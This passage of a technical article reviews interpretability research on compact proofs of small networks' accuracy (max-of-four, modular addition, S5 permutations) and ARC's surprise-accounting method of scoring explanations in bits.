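| Subcubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
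| Approximate S | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Approximate D | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
| Approximate S and D | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Approximate S, with the cheapest limit on its error | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| The same, with D approximated too | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

At this size, the approximations lower the bound without reducing computation, because all of these programs still multiply out V in full, which keeps the count at about 2^21 or 2^22. Even in a larger network, they would reduce computation only modestly until someone found a more efficient way to handle V.

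### How much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives each proof's unexplained dimensionality, which measures how much of the network the proof treats as a black box. It is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. Exhaustive evaluation assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64^4 inputs, a total of 64^5, or 2^30, values. The cubic proof uses the split into paths, so it needs only the entries of the three large tables and the two small ones for position. There are 12,800 of these, which is 2^14 to the nearest power of two.

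The shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and Gross and colleagues conclude that compact proofs both require and provide understanding. The claim that they require it seems well supported, since programs that used little compute and ignored the network's structure gave vacuous bounds. The evidence that they also provide it is weaker. One example is that replacing every row of D with the average row had little effect on the bound, which confirms that D hardly depends on the last token.

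Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A proof that uses more of an explanation discards more of the network, so small errors in the explanation lower the bound. Within one type of proof, however, networks that fit the explanation better have better bounds. They measured fit as the ratio of the strength of the main product in S to that of the next one. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in this ratio goes with a rise of about 0.02 in the bound as a share of the true accuracy. The trend accounts for 41% of the variation between networks, and for 22% to 42% in the networks trained on longer sequences.

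This supports the idea that proofs can be used to judge how good an explanation is, but only for one kind of inaccuracy in networks that all use the same mechanism. Part of the relationship also holds by construction, because a weaker remainder leaves less error for the proof to allow for.

### Why worst-case errors grow

The lowest bounds in the table come from programs that limit the error in S without multiplying the matrices behind it. A small example shows why this is difficult. If two 32-by-32 matrices have entries of 0.1 or -0.1 with random signs, each entry in their product is a sum of 32 terms, each 0.01 or -0.01. Most of these terms cancel, but a bound based only on the sizes of the entries has to allow for all the terms having the same sign.

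| Matrices multiplied | Terms in each entry | Typical size of an entry | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.018 | 3.28 |

Each multiplication makes the typical entry smaller and the worst case larger. With four matrices, the worst case is 181 times the typical size.

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, two of which have 64 rows because they contain the tokens' vectors. In the closely studied network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from all four and examined the remainder. Multiplied out, it changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. These figures are from before the division by the square root of 32, and on that scale one step up in token size is worth about 7. The remainder is therefore harmless, but the cheaper ways of showing this give very different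 limits:

| Way of limiting the remainder's effect | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices into two groups, then combine worst cases | 5.67 |
| Combine the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Combine worst cases across all four matrices | 97 |
| Combine the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

A limit of 5.67 is less than one step in token size. With this limit and an approximate D, the bound for this network was 0.635. A limit of 97 corresponds to about 14 steps, so the program can prove that the largest token receives the most attention only if it is about 14 steps above all smaller ones. By a rough count, 40% of sequences meet that condition. With the limit of 97, Gross and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.293.

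This remainder turned out to have some structure, although they call such remainders structureless noise. When they replaced the entries of the four matrices with random values of similar size, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the real figure is roughly four standard deviations higher. They suspect that training tolerates larger errors for large tokens because a large maximum tends to be further above the next-largest token.

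Filan asked why anyone would avoid multiplying the matrices, since this takes little computation compared with running every input. Gross agreed that the multiplication isn't that bad, even in large networks. It becomes difficult when there are non-linear steps between the matrices, because then there is no single product to compute in advance, and a proof has to cover all the ways the steps might interact.

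### What the operation counts leave out

The counts cover only the work of checking a proof. They exclude the time researchers spent studying the network and the search for the gaps, since the program receives a finished list and only has to verify it. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the straightforward way to find the gaps takes longer than exhaustive evaluation, though they expect it would be easy to speed up.

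Mathematicians usually judge proofs this way too, and it makes sense for measuring how much an explanation compresses. But it is misleading for someone who only wants a guarantee for one network. Exhaustive evaluation takes only a minute or two for four numbers and gives an exact result. Deriving a proof is easier to justify when many networks can share it. The programs written for the first network also worked on the other 150, and on 604 more trained with longer sequences or a larger set of tokens.

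Random sampling is a stronger alternative to the proof than exhaustive evaluation is. With 10,000 random sequences, a tester would usually estimate the accuracy of one of these networks to within a tenth of a percentage point. Most people would find that estimate more informative about average accuracy than a guaranteed minimum of 95%. The proof's advantage is that it identifies particular groups of sequences as correct, so it stays valid if some groups become more common in use. However, if the network mostly received sequences from the groups that the proof counts as wrong, the bound would fall towards zero.

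The table V remains the largest gap in the account. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound its behaviour without multiplying it out. They know that the head copies tokens but not how. The head works with vectors of 32 values and must distinguish 64 tokens, so V can't be a perfect copying table, and nobody has explained how the weights still make the right entry the largest in nearly every row. They also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They developed the account first, using ordinary interpretability methods, and then used the proofs to measure how much of the behaviour it covered.

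### An estimate instead of a guarantee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, took the growth of worst-case errors as a reason to look for something weaker than proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It is also hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, the digits of pi look random, so we would expect a tenth of them to be zeros, but no one has proved it.

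ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the four matrices of random signs, this would give an entry size of about 0.018 instead of allowing for 3.28.

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, drafted an estimate of this kind for the maximum-of-four network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

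Such an estimate is not a guarantee. It may be too high or too low, and it has to change if someone discovers further structure. For example, treating the remainder in the attention scores as random would predict a largest difference of 1.31, but the real one is nearly 1.85. That error is harmless here. But if the reason for wanting a guarantee is that a network might fail in some rare and unexpected way, an estimate made by assuming there is nothing unexpected leaves out those failures. ARC hopes that a thorough search for structure will make the conclusions robust, and it scores explanations in bits to compare them.

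Gross is more optimistic about proofs. He told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to extending them to larger networks, and mentioned projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. He also thinks researchers could prove what they can about the structured parts and use sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. Filan suggested computing a random selection of entries in a matrix product to check that they are small. Gross thought this might work but had not pursued the details.

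### Proofs for other networks

Later studies have applied compact proofs to modular addition and to group operations such as composing permutations. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the method generally, as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. It can therefore assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, whichever technique produced it.

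*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) aims to derive the proofs from explanations found automatically. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the internal values of the first as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Its features extend across layers, which makes it more suitable for a proof about the whole network than an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which describes one layer at a time.

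Gross outlined the plan in his interview with Filan. The program first calculates what the accuracy would be if the crosscoder's description were perfect. It then bounds how far the description is from the real inputs and how much that difference could grow through the network. Doing this separately for every input would save no computation over exhaustive testing, so the program follows each feature separately and adds up the effects. That is valid only if the features barely affect one another. The program therefore has to bound the interaction between each pair of features, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of features. Where three or more features interact strongly, the bound would be loose unless the proof treated them as a group, which would make the proof longer.

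## Using proofs to find gaps in an explanation

Gross and colleagues learned little new about their networks from writing the proofs. The same method revealed more about networks trained on modular addition and permutations. Previously published explanations of these networks agreed well with their outputs on every input, but attempts to turn the explanations into proofs showed that each one left out an important step.

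### What enumeration left open in modular addition

The Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues adds two numbers modulo 59. It places each number on a circle, so that the number a has the angle ka, where k is 2π/59 times one of the network's frequencies. It then takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoint's horizontal coordinate is

```
(cos(ka) + cos(kb)) / 2 = cos(k(a-b)/2) * cos(k(a+b)/2)
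```

and the vertical coordinate is the same with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore contains the sum a + b, but at half the angle needed to compare it with a possible answer c. Only the ReLU layer can double the angle, because the rest of this network is linear.

Zhong and colleagues found that the logits follow the formula

```
logit(a, b, c) ≈ |cos(k(a-b)/2)| * cos(k(a+b-c))
```

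When they kept only one circle in the network's encoding of the numbers, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in all 205,379 logits. The Clock formula, which lacks the first factor, accounted for about 75%.

That fit is excellent, but it only shows that the layer doubles the angle, not how it does so. Yip and colleagues point out that the evidence for the doubling came from recording the layer's outputs on all 3,481 pairs. Zhong and colleagues gave an example of how ReLUs could double the angle. The difference |cos t| - |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLUs can produce an absolute value. They added that the circuits in trained networks are more complicated.

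Trying to write a proof about this network soon reveals the gap. Unless the doubling can be derived from the weights, a program has to run the layer on every pair, which saves no computation over exhaustive evaluation.

### The ReLU layer as an integral

Yip and colleagues examined the 512 hidden units, or neurons, of one network with the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each neuron has one main frequency, which is almost always the same for its input and its output weights. For most neurons, this frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% in the output weights. The input to neuron i is then roughly proportional to

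```
cos(k(a-b)/2) * cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ_i)
```

where φ_i is the neuron's input phase, a fixed shift along the wave. Its output weight for the answer c is roughly proportional to cos(kc + ψ_i), where ψ_i is the output phase. When Yip and colleagues plotted the two phases against each other, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. The phases are also spread around the whole circle.

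These regularities are enough to derive the doubling:

1. The factor cos(k(a-b)/2) is the same for every neuron with this frequency, so its size can move outside the ReLU. If it is negative, the minus sign left inside has the same effect as shifting the input phase by half a turn. The output phase then shifts by a full turn, which changes nothing.
2. Each neuron now contributes ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ_i)] × cos(kc + 2φ_i), multiplied by a weight. This is the area of a rectangle whose height is the value of a curve at φ_i and whose width is the weight.
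3. With enough rectangles, the sum is close to the area under the curve, which is an integral over φ from -π to π.
4. Let θ = k(a+b)/2 + φ. The ReLU is zero except when θ is between -π/2 and π/2, where it equals cos θ. The other factor becomes cos(2θ - k(a+b-c)).
5. This factor expands into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part cancels because it is positive on one side of zero and equally negative on the other.

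The result is

```
integral from -pi to pi of ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] * cos(kc + 2φ) dφ
  = cos(k(a+b-c)) * integral from -pi/2 to pi/2 of cos(θ) * cos(2θ) dθ
  = (2/3) * cos(k(a+b-c))
```

Multiplying by the factor from step 1 gives the formula of Zhong and colleagues, up to a constant. Their example with absolute values is a coarse version of the same method. For c = 0, four neurons with phases a quarter of a turn apart compute exactly |cos t| - |sin t|, where t = k(a+b)/2. The trained network averages 128 neurons per frequency.

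### How far the sum can be from the integral

Yip and colleagues then bounded the difference between the sum and the integral without running the network on any pairs. They split each ReLU into x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so they concentrated on the |x|/2 part. The curve for that part has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle that matches its height at φ_i is wrong at any other point by at most twice that point's distance from φ_i. Adding up these possible errors takes one short calculation per neuron. The total does not depend on a, b or c, so it covers every pair and every answer. A further term allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

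| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running all pairs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous. The computation needed for the bound grows linearly with the number of parameters, whereas running the layer on every input takes computation proportional to the number of parameters times the number of pairs. One of the layer's two matrices has 65,536 weights, and applying it to all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications.

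The proved limits are still 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. The main reason seems to be that the phases are irregularly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is nearly as irregular as random placement. With 128 evenly spaced phases, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.18. In the real network, the errors of neighbouring rectangles largely cancel, and Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to bound this effect without much computation. The loose limit therefore reveals another gap in the explanation, which doesn't cover how the network arranges its rectangles so that the errors cancel.

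The result also doesn't bound the network's accuracy, because it leaves out the neurons' smaller frequencies, their biases and the paths that bypass the ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound on the logits as future work, so exhaustive evaluation is still the only way to guarantee that this network adds correctly.

They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons failed to match. Of those 100 networks, 78 followed the doubling rule closely at every frequency, and 54 had roughly even spacing by a loose criterion. The 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 295 of them the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median proved limit for these was 47% of the vacuous level. The integral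 is clearly a common solution, but about a third of the networks did not fully pass the first check.

### A gap that showed up in the logits

Another omission came to light when Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the recorded logits of the whole network, without isolating a circle. The Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variance and the Clock formula for 98%, although the network was supposed to use the Pizza method. When they kept only the |x| part of each ReLU, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% and the Clock formula for 85%.

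The cause was a smaller wave in the neurons' inputs, usually with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to -cos(k(a-b)) × cos(k(a+b-c)) to the logits. This helps with the hardest inputs, where a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is close to the centre, so the factor |cos(k(a-b)/2)| is close to zero and the main wave hardly separates the answers. For the same inputs, cos(k(a-b)) is close to -1, so the extra term is largest for the correct answer.

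Zhong and colleagues had also described this term, but they judged it unimportant for predictions because their network's main circles were enough for 99.7% accuracy. The term affects the margins more than the answers. Anyone attempting a proof would eventually have had to deal with it, but it was much easier to notice in the full record of logits.

### Two explanations of the permutation networks

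Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their S5 networks, which combine two rearrangements of five objects, work by multiplying matrices. The matrices come from representations, each of which assigns a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying one rearrangement after the other. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them with its ReLUs and compares the product with each possible answer.

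Their evidence looked strong, but they did not explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices. Removing the main component of the product from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from treating all 120 answers as equally likely. Replacing the neurons' values with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the network uses cosets instead. The 24 rearrangements that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup, since combining any two of them gives another. This subgroup has five cosets, each made up of the 24 rearrangements that send that object to one of the five places.

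A typical neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. Suppose that the rearrangement applied first moves it from place 5 to place p, and that the other one moves whatever is in place q to place 1. The object ends up in place 1 exactly when p equals q. The neuron adds one number that depends on p to another that depends on q:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
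|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for p | -4 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for q | 4 | 2 | 0 | -2 | -4 |

The sum is zero when p and q are equal. If it is positive, the neuron passes it on and raises the scores of all answers that do not move the object from place 5 to place 1. The ReLU discards negative sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed must cover those cases. There are 25 such tests, one for each starting place and destination, and together they identify every rearrangement.

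Stander and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all neurons across 128 networks, then altered the networks to test their explanation. All the results agreed with it. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group in this task has only trivial subgroups, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks.

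| Alteration | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both encodings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are almost the same. Stander and colleagues had given particular weight to the last alteration because it reduced the loss, which the matrix explanation did not predict. Wu and colleagues explain the reduction more simply. If the x/2 parts of the ReLUs cancel, replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles what remains, which makes an already accurate network more confident. The alterations could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results support it only weakly.

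### From an explanation to a verifier

Wu and colleagues then tried to prove the accuracy of S5 networks from each explanation. Their program, called a verifier, takes the weights and a description of what each neuron is supposed to do. As in the proofs for the maximum, the bound holds even if the description is wrong. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised model, a network of the same shape that follows the explanation exactly.
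2. For each input pair, it finds a lower bound on the idealised model's margin.
3. It finds an upper bound on the distance between the two networks. This is the most by which any wrong answer's logit could differ, plus the amount by which the correct answer's logit could be lower in the real network.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the distance.

Suppose the idealised model's margin is 10. If wrong answers can gain at most 3 in the real network and the correct answer can lose at most 4, the correct answer still leads by at least 3. If the possible changes add up to 12, the verifier counts the pair as wrong, even though the network may be right.

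For the coset explanation, the verifier builds the idealised model by averaging the weights within each coset. The explanation leaves much open, and the verifier has to assume the worst case for all of it. The numbers for p and q must cancel when p equals q, but the explanation does not specify their sum in other cases. If they nearly cancelled there too, the test would be useless. The output weights must be lower for one set of answers than for the rest, but by no particular amount. The explanation also leaves out the biases added to the logits, which are large in trained networks.

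The explanation that Wu and colleagues propose instead specifies how the neurons work together. In the most common case, it uses five points spread evenly over a sphere in four dimensions. The matrix M(x) of a rearrangement x turns the sphere so that the five points change places with one another. Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of points, b and b', and all 25 pairs occur with equal weight. If the network applies y first and then x, the logit of a possible answer z is

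```
logit(z) = - sum over all 25 pairs (b, b') of
           (b · M(z)b') * ReLU[b · M(x)a - a · M(y)b']
```

Here a is a direction shared by all the neurons in the group, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Changing x or y only rearranges the points, so the same 25 pairs appear in a different order. The logits therefore depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer. This gives the idealised model the same margin on all 14,400 input pairs, so running it once is enough to find that margin.

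The correct answer scores highest because of the pairs in which the two points coincide after the shuffle. The ReLU is zero for these pairs, and for the correct answer they are also the pairs with the largest products. Every product lowers a candidate's score, so the correct answer's score drops the least. Wu and colleagues prove that no other answer can score higher in this case.

This account also explains the earlier studies' findings. Each neuron's input takes only five values, one per coset, and the weights come from a single representation. The account resolves a puzzle from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks often learned one four-dimensional representation but much more rarely learned another of the same size. The common one needs 5 points and so at least 25 neurons. The rarer one needs 10 points and 100 neurons, which is most of the 128 in the networks that Wu and colleagues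 trained.

### What the verifiers proved

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Exhaustive evaluation gave an average accuracy of 100%, but the coset verifier gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. The idealised models had positive margins, but the bound on how far the real networks could differ from them was larger than those margins. They also trained networks without biases to remove one of the known problems, but the bounds were still vacuous.

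The verifier based on sets of points proved an average bound of 50.4%, but most networks had bounds close to either 100% or zero. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the explanation in a specific way. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7 is about 50.4, the 45 deviating networks contributed almost nothing to the overall average.

The fairer measure of the explanation is 50.4%, because Wu and colleagues looked for deviations after seeing which networks had poor bounds. The explanation covers less on other tasks. Deviations appeared in 48% of the networks trained on S4 (the rearrangements of four objects) and 78% of those trained on A5 (the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps). Attempts to adapt the proofs to the loss gave no meaningful bounds, so even the successful proofs guarantee correct answers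 but little about confidence.

### A wrong explanation or a weak proof

A bound can fail because the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or because the explanation is right but the proof makes too many worst-case assumptions, as the proofs for the maximum that used the least compute did. The bound alone doesn't show which is the case, and neither does more testing, since all these networks give the right answers.

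Wu and colleagues could separate them in many cases because their explanation sets two conditions on the weights that anyone can check without computing a bound. The direction a must be the same for all neurons in a group, and every pair of points must be present. In some of the failed networks, a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In other failed networks, some pairs were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral, but they have not shown this.

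The proofs for these 45 networks therefore failed because the explanation was wrong for them. This is the best evidence that failed proofs are useful. All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues described, so someone who checked only those properties would have concluded that the same explanation covered every network.

Wu and colleagues report bounds of at least 95% for 45 networks, which leaves about ten with lower bounds but no known deviation from the explanation. From the published averages, the bounds for these ten or so must average between 54% and 77%. The proof may give bounds that are too low for them, or they may deviate in a way that nobody has noticed. The automatic labelling of the neurons could also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe its clustering step as fragile, so they ran the process several times per network and kept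 the description with the highest bound. This is legitimate because every bound is valid, but a low bound may reflect a bad description of a network that does fit the explanation.

The 0% bound for cosets is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof is itself informal. They do not treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation. The coset pattern is real, and their own account implies it. The failure shows more convincingly that the pattern alone, as they formalised it, doesn't determine the answers. The list of things the pattern leaves open is better evidence for this than the 0% bound.

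### How little time the proofs save

The successful verifier took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for exhaustive evaluation, but it gives a lower bound on accuracy instead of the exact value. Its time also excludes finding the description of the neurons. If that takes longer than the 1.45 seconds saved, exhaustive evaluation is faster overall.

The verifier still goes through every input, computing the hidden neurons' values for all 14,400 pairs to bound the distance between the networks. It saves work by not computing all 120 logits for each pair, so the main term in its operation count grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. This would matter more for larger tasks such as S6, which has six objects and 720 rearrangements. If the running times grew in proportion to the operation counts and the hidden layer stayed the same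 size, exhaustive evaluation for S6 would take about eight minutes and the verifier about 27 seconds.

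## Measuring an explanation in bits

The verifier that Wu and colleagues built proved an average accuracy of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds per network. These are separate figures in different units, and nothing in the method determines how much accuracy is worth how much computation. ARC proposes a single score, called surprise accounting. It measures both the size of an explanation and whatever the explanation fails to account for in bits, so that the two can be added:

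```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise that remains, given the explanation
```

An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise, ten heads in a row have ten, and an event that was certain has none. The explanation relies on facts about the network, and its surprise counts the ones that could easily have been otherwise. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the network's behaviour still looks to someone who knows those facts. ARC compares the two parts to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. The sum resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to weigh how well a model fits against how many parameters it has.

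### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit, a network made of logic gates. An AND gate gives TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate gives TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT reverses its input. The circuit has eight inputs. Its top half combines them in pairs through four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half has the same shape and takes the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Each of the 15 gates has two input connections, and any of these 30 connections may carry a NOT. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, even though its arrangement looks random.

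Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each run in an exhaustive evaluation.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise drops to 256 × log2(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

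The NOTs also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Among the eight connections nearest the inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT, and in all later pairs either both do or neither does. Corresponding gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite values. If one of these gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite too. If they are the same type, their outputs agree half the time, as unrelated values would. For someone who doesn't know the gate types, the correlation between the halves goes from -1 to -0.5 after one layer. It halves again at each later layer and is -0.125 at the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. There are 15 pairs of connections, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits.

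The last step is to notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B", and applying this gate by gate shows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. This step takes 7 more bits, one per pair of gates, and completes the explanation.

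| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the 23-bit explanation is a proof. The others describe features also found in many circuits that don't always output TRUE. For example, the circuit "(x1 and x2) or (not x1 and not x2)" has the final OR and the pattern of NOTs, but it outputs FALSE when x1 is TRUE and x2 is FALSE. The figures of 75% and 78.125% come from treating the unknown details as coin tosses. Once the gate types are also known, no remaining unknown detail can affect the conclusion, which holds whatever the top half computes.

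However, the best available explanation need not be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random, ARC would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

"Always TRUE" is a much shorter description of the table, but it doesn't lower the total because it gives no reason to expect this particular circuit to follow the rule. The rule "output the maximum" has the same weakness for the networks Gross and colleagues studied.

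### When to stop looking

ARC can rule out another, unnoticed pattern in this case, barring a fluke, because its researcher built the circuit. He randomly chose the 7 gates of the top half and which of its 14 possible NOTs to include, made a negated copy, and joined the two halves with an OR. If coin tosses had decided every gate and every NOT in the whole circuit, it would have had the required 23 features about once in 8.4 million attempts. The construction therefore involved 23 bits of selection, which ARC calls optimisation, and the explanation accounts for all 23.

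ARC's stopping rule generalises this comparison. If an explanation's total surprise matches the bits of optimisation used to produce the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A much higher total suggests there is more structure to find.

The 21 random choices in the top half add no bits to the explanation, because it works for any of them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account that ARC published, relates ideas like this to sophistication. Roughly, the sophistication of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member. Here the set contains every circuit whose bottom half negates its top half, and no other property of this circuit affects the result.

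The stopping rule also determines when a lookup table is a good enough explanation. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 256 input combinations and trains a network to reproduce the results. Getting them all right takes 256 bits of selection, and a table of the results also takes 256 bits. The answers have no pattern, so no explanation is likely to improve on the table. For the circuit that always outputs TRUE, the same kind of table scores 256 against 23 and is a poor explanation. ARC takes the same view of networks that memorise facts. The table will do unless an account of how the network generalises has a lower total.

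This position is milder than that of Yip and colleagues, who do not accept enumeration as an explanation. By ARC's measure, whether a complete table explains a network depends on how much structure the network has.

### Networks that read real numbers

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as test cases for full explanation. ARC now treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of a network's average behaviour deduced from its weights without running sampled inputs. A very crude example is estimating the accuracy at 10% because there are ten possible answers.

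The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent neural networks, which read one number at a time and carry the values of their hidden units from each step to the next. The inputs are real numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Nobody can list all the possible inputs. Even if each number had only 32 bits, there would be about 18 billion billion sequences of two numbers.

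Checking every case can be replaced by checking a finite number of input regions. Within each region, the same ReLU units are active, meaning that their output is not zero. Because the set of active units is fixed, the network computes a single linear formula throughout the region.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
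| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

### Ten weights and an error rate of 1 in 13,000

ARC first rescales the hidden units of the smallest network so that their input weights become exactly +1 and -1. This changes none of the outputs. If the units are u and v and the numbers are x and y, the network computes

```
after reading x:   u  = ReLU(x)
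                   v  = ReLU(-x)
after reading y:   u' = ReLU( y - a*u + b*v)
                   v' = ReLU(-y + c*u - d*v)

D = Q*v' - P*u'
```

D is the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so D should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. In the trained network, a and d are between 0 and 1, b and c are at least 1, and P and Q are positive. When x is positive, v is zero and there are three regions:

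| Value of y | Active units | D | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above c·x | u' | -P·(y - a·x) | Always right |
| Below a·x | v' | Q·(c·x - y) | Always right |
| Between a·x and c·x | Both | (aP + cQ)·x - (P + Q)·y | Right except in a thin sliver |

In the region where both units are active, the network should switch its answer where y = x. It would do so if the coefficients aP + cQ and P + Q were equal. ARC found that they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore switches along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and it is wrong only between that line and y = x.

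Near a slope of 1, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope is an angle of 1/4,096 radians. Negative values of x give three more regions and another sliver of about the same width. Two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution are equally likely to point in any direction on the plane, so the error rate is the combined angle of the slivers divided by a full turn:

```
error rate ≈ (2/4096) / (2*pi) = 1 / (2*pi*2048) ≈ 1/13,000
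```

The rate calculated from the weights is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network. Estimating the rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of runs, while the calculation takes only a handful of operations and also identifies which inputs fail.

ARC then adds up the surprise of everything it had to check:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1 | 4 |
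| Which coefficient is larger in the four regions with one active unit | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two regions with both units active | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Two matches between coefficients hold to within 1 part in 2,048, and each is worth 11 bits. The rescaling adds no bits because it works for any weights, and the remaining surprise is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since the network could hardly be this accurate unless those coefficients were nearly equal. ARC is "relatively comfortable" in calling the result a full understanding.

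If ARC had checked only that the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 32, it would have saved 12 bits. But a mismatch of 1 part in 32 would mean an error rate of about 1 in 200, so the much lower actual rate would have been surprising.

### The 32-weight network

Going through the regions one by one works for a network with ten weights but becomes a poor explanation as networks get deeper, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Each region adds some surprise, so the total surprise eventually exceeds what training could have put into the weights. ARC already considers a list of regions inadequate for the 32-weight network.

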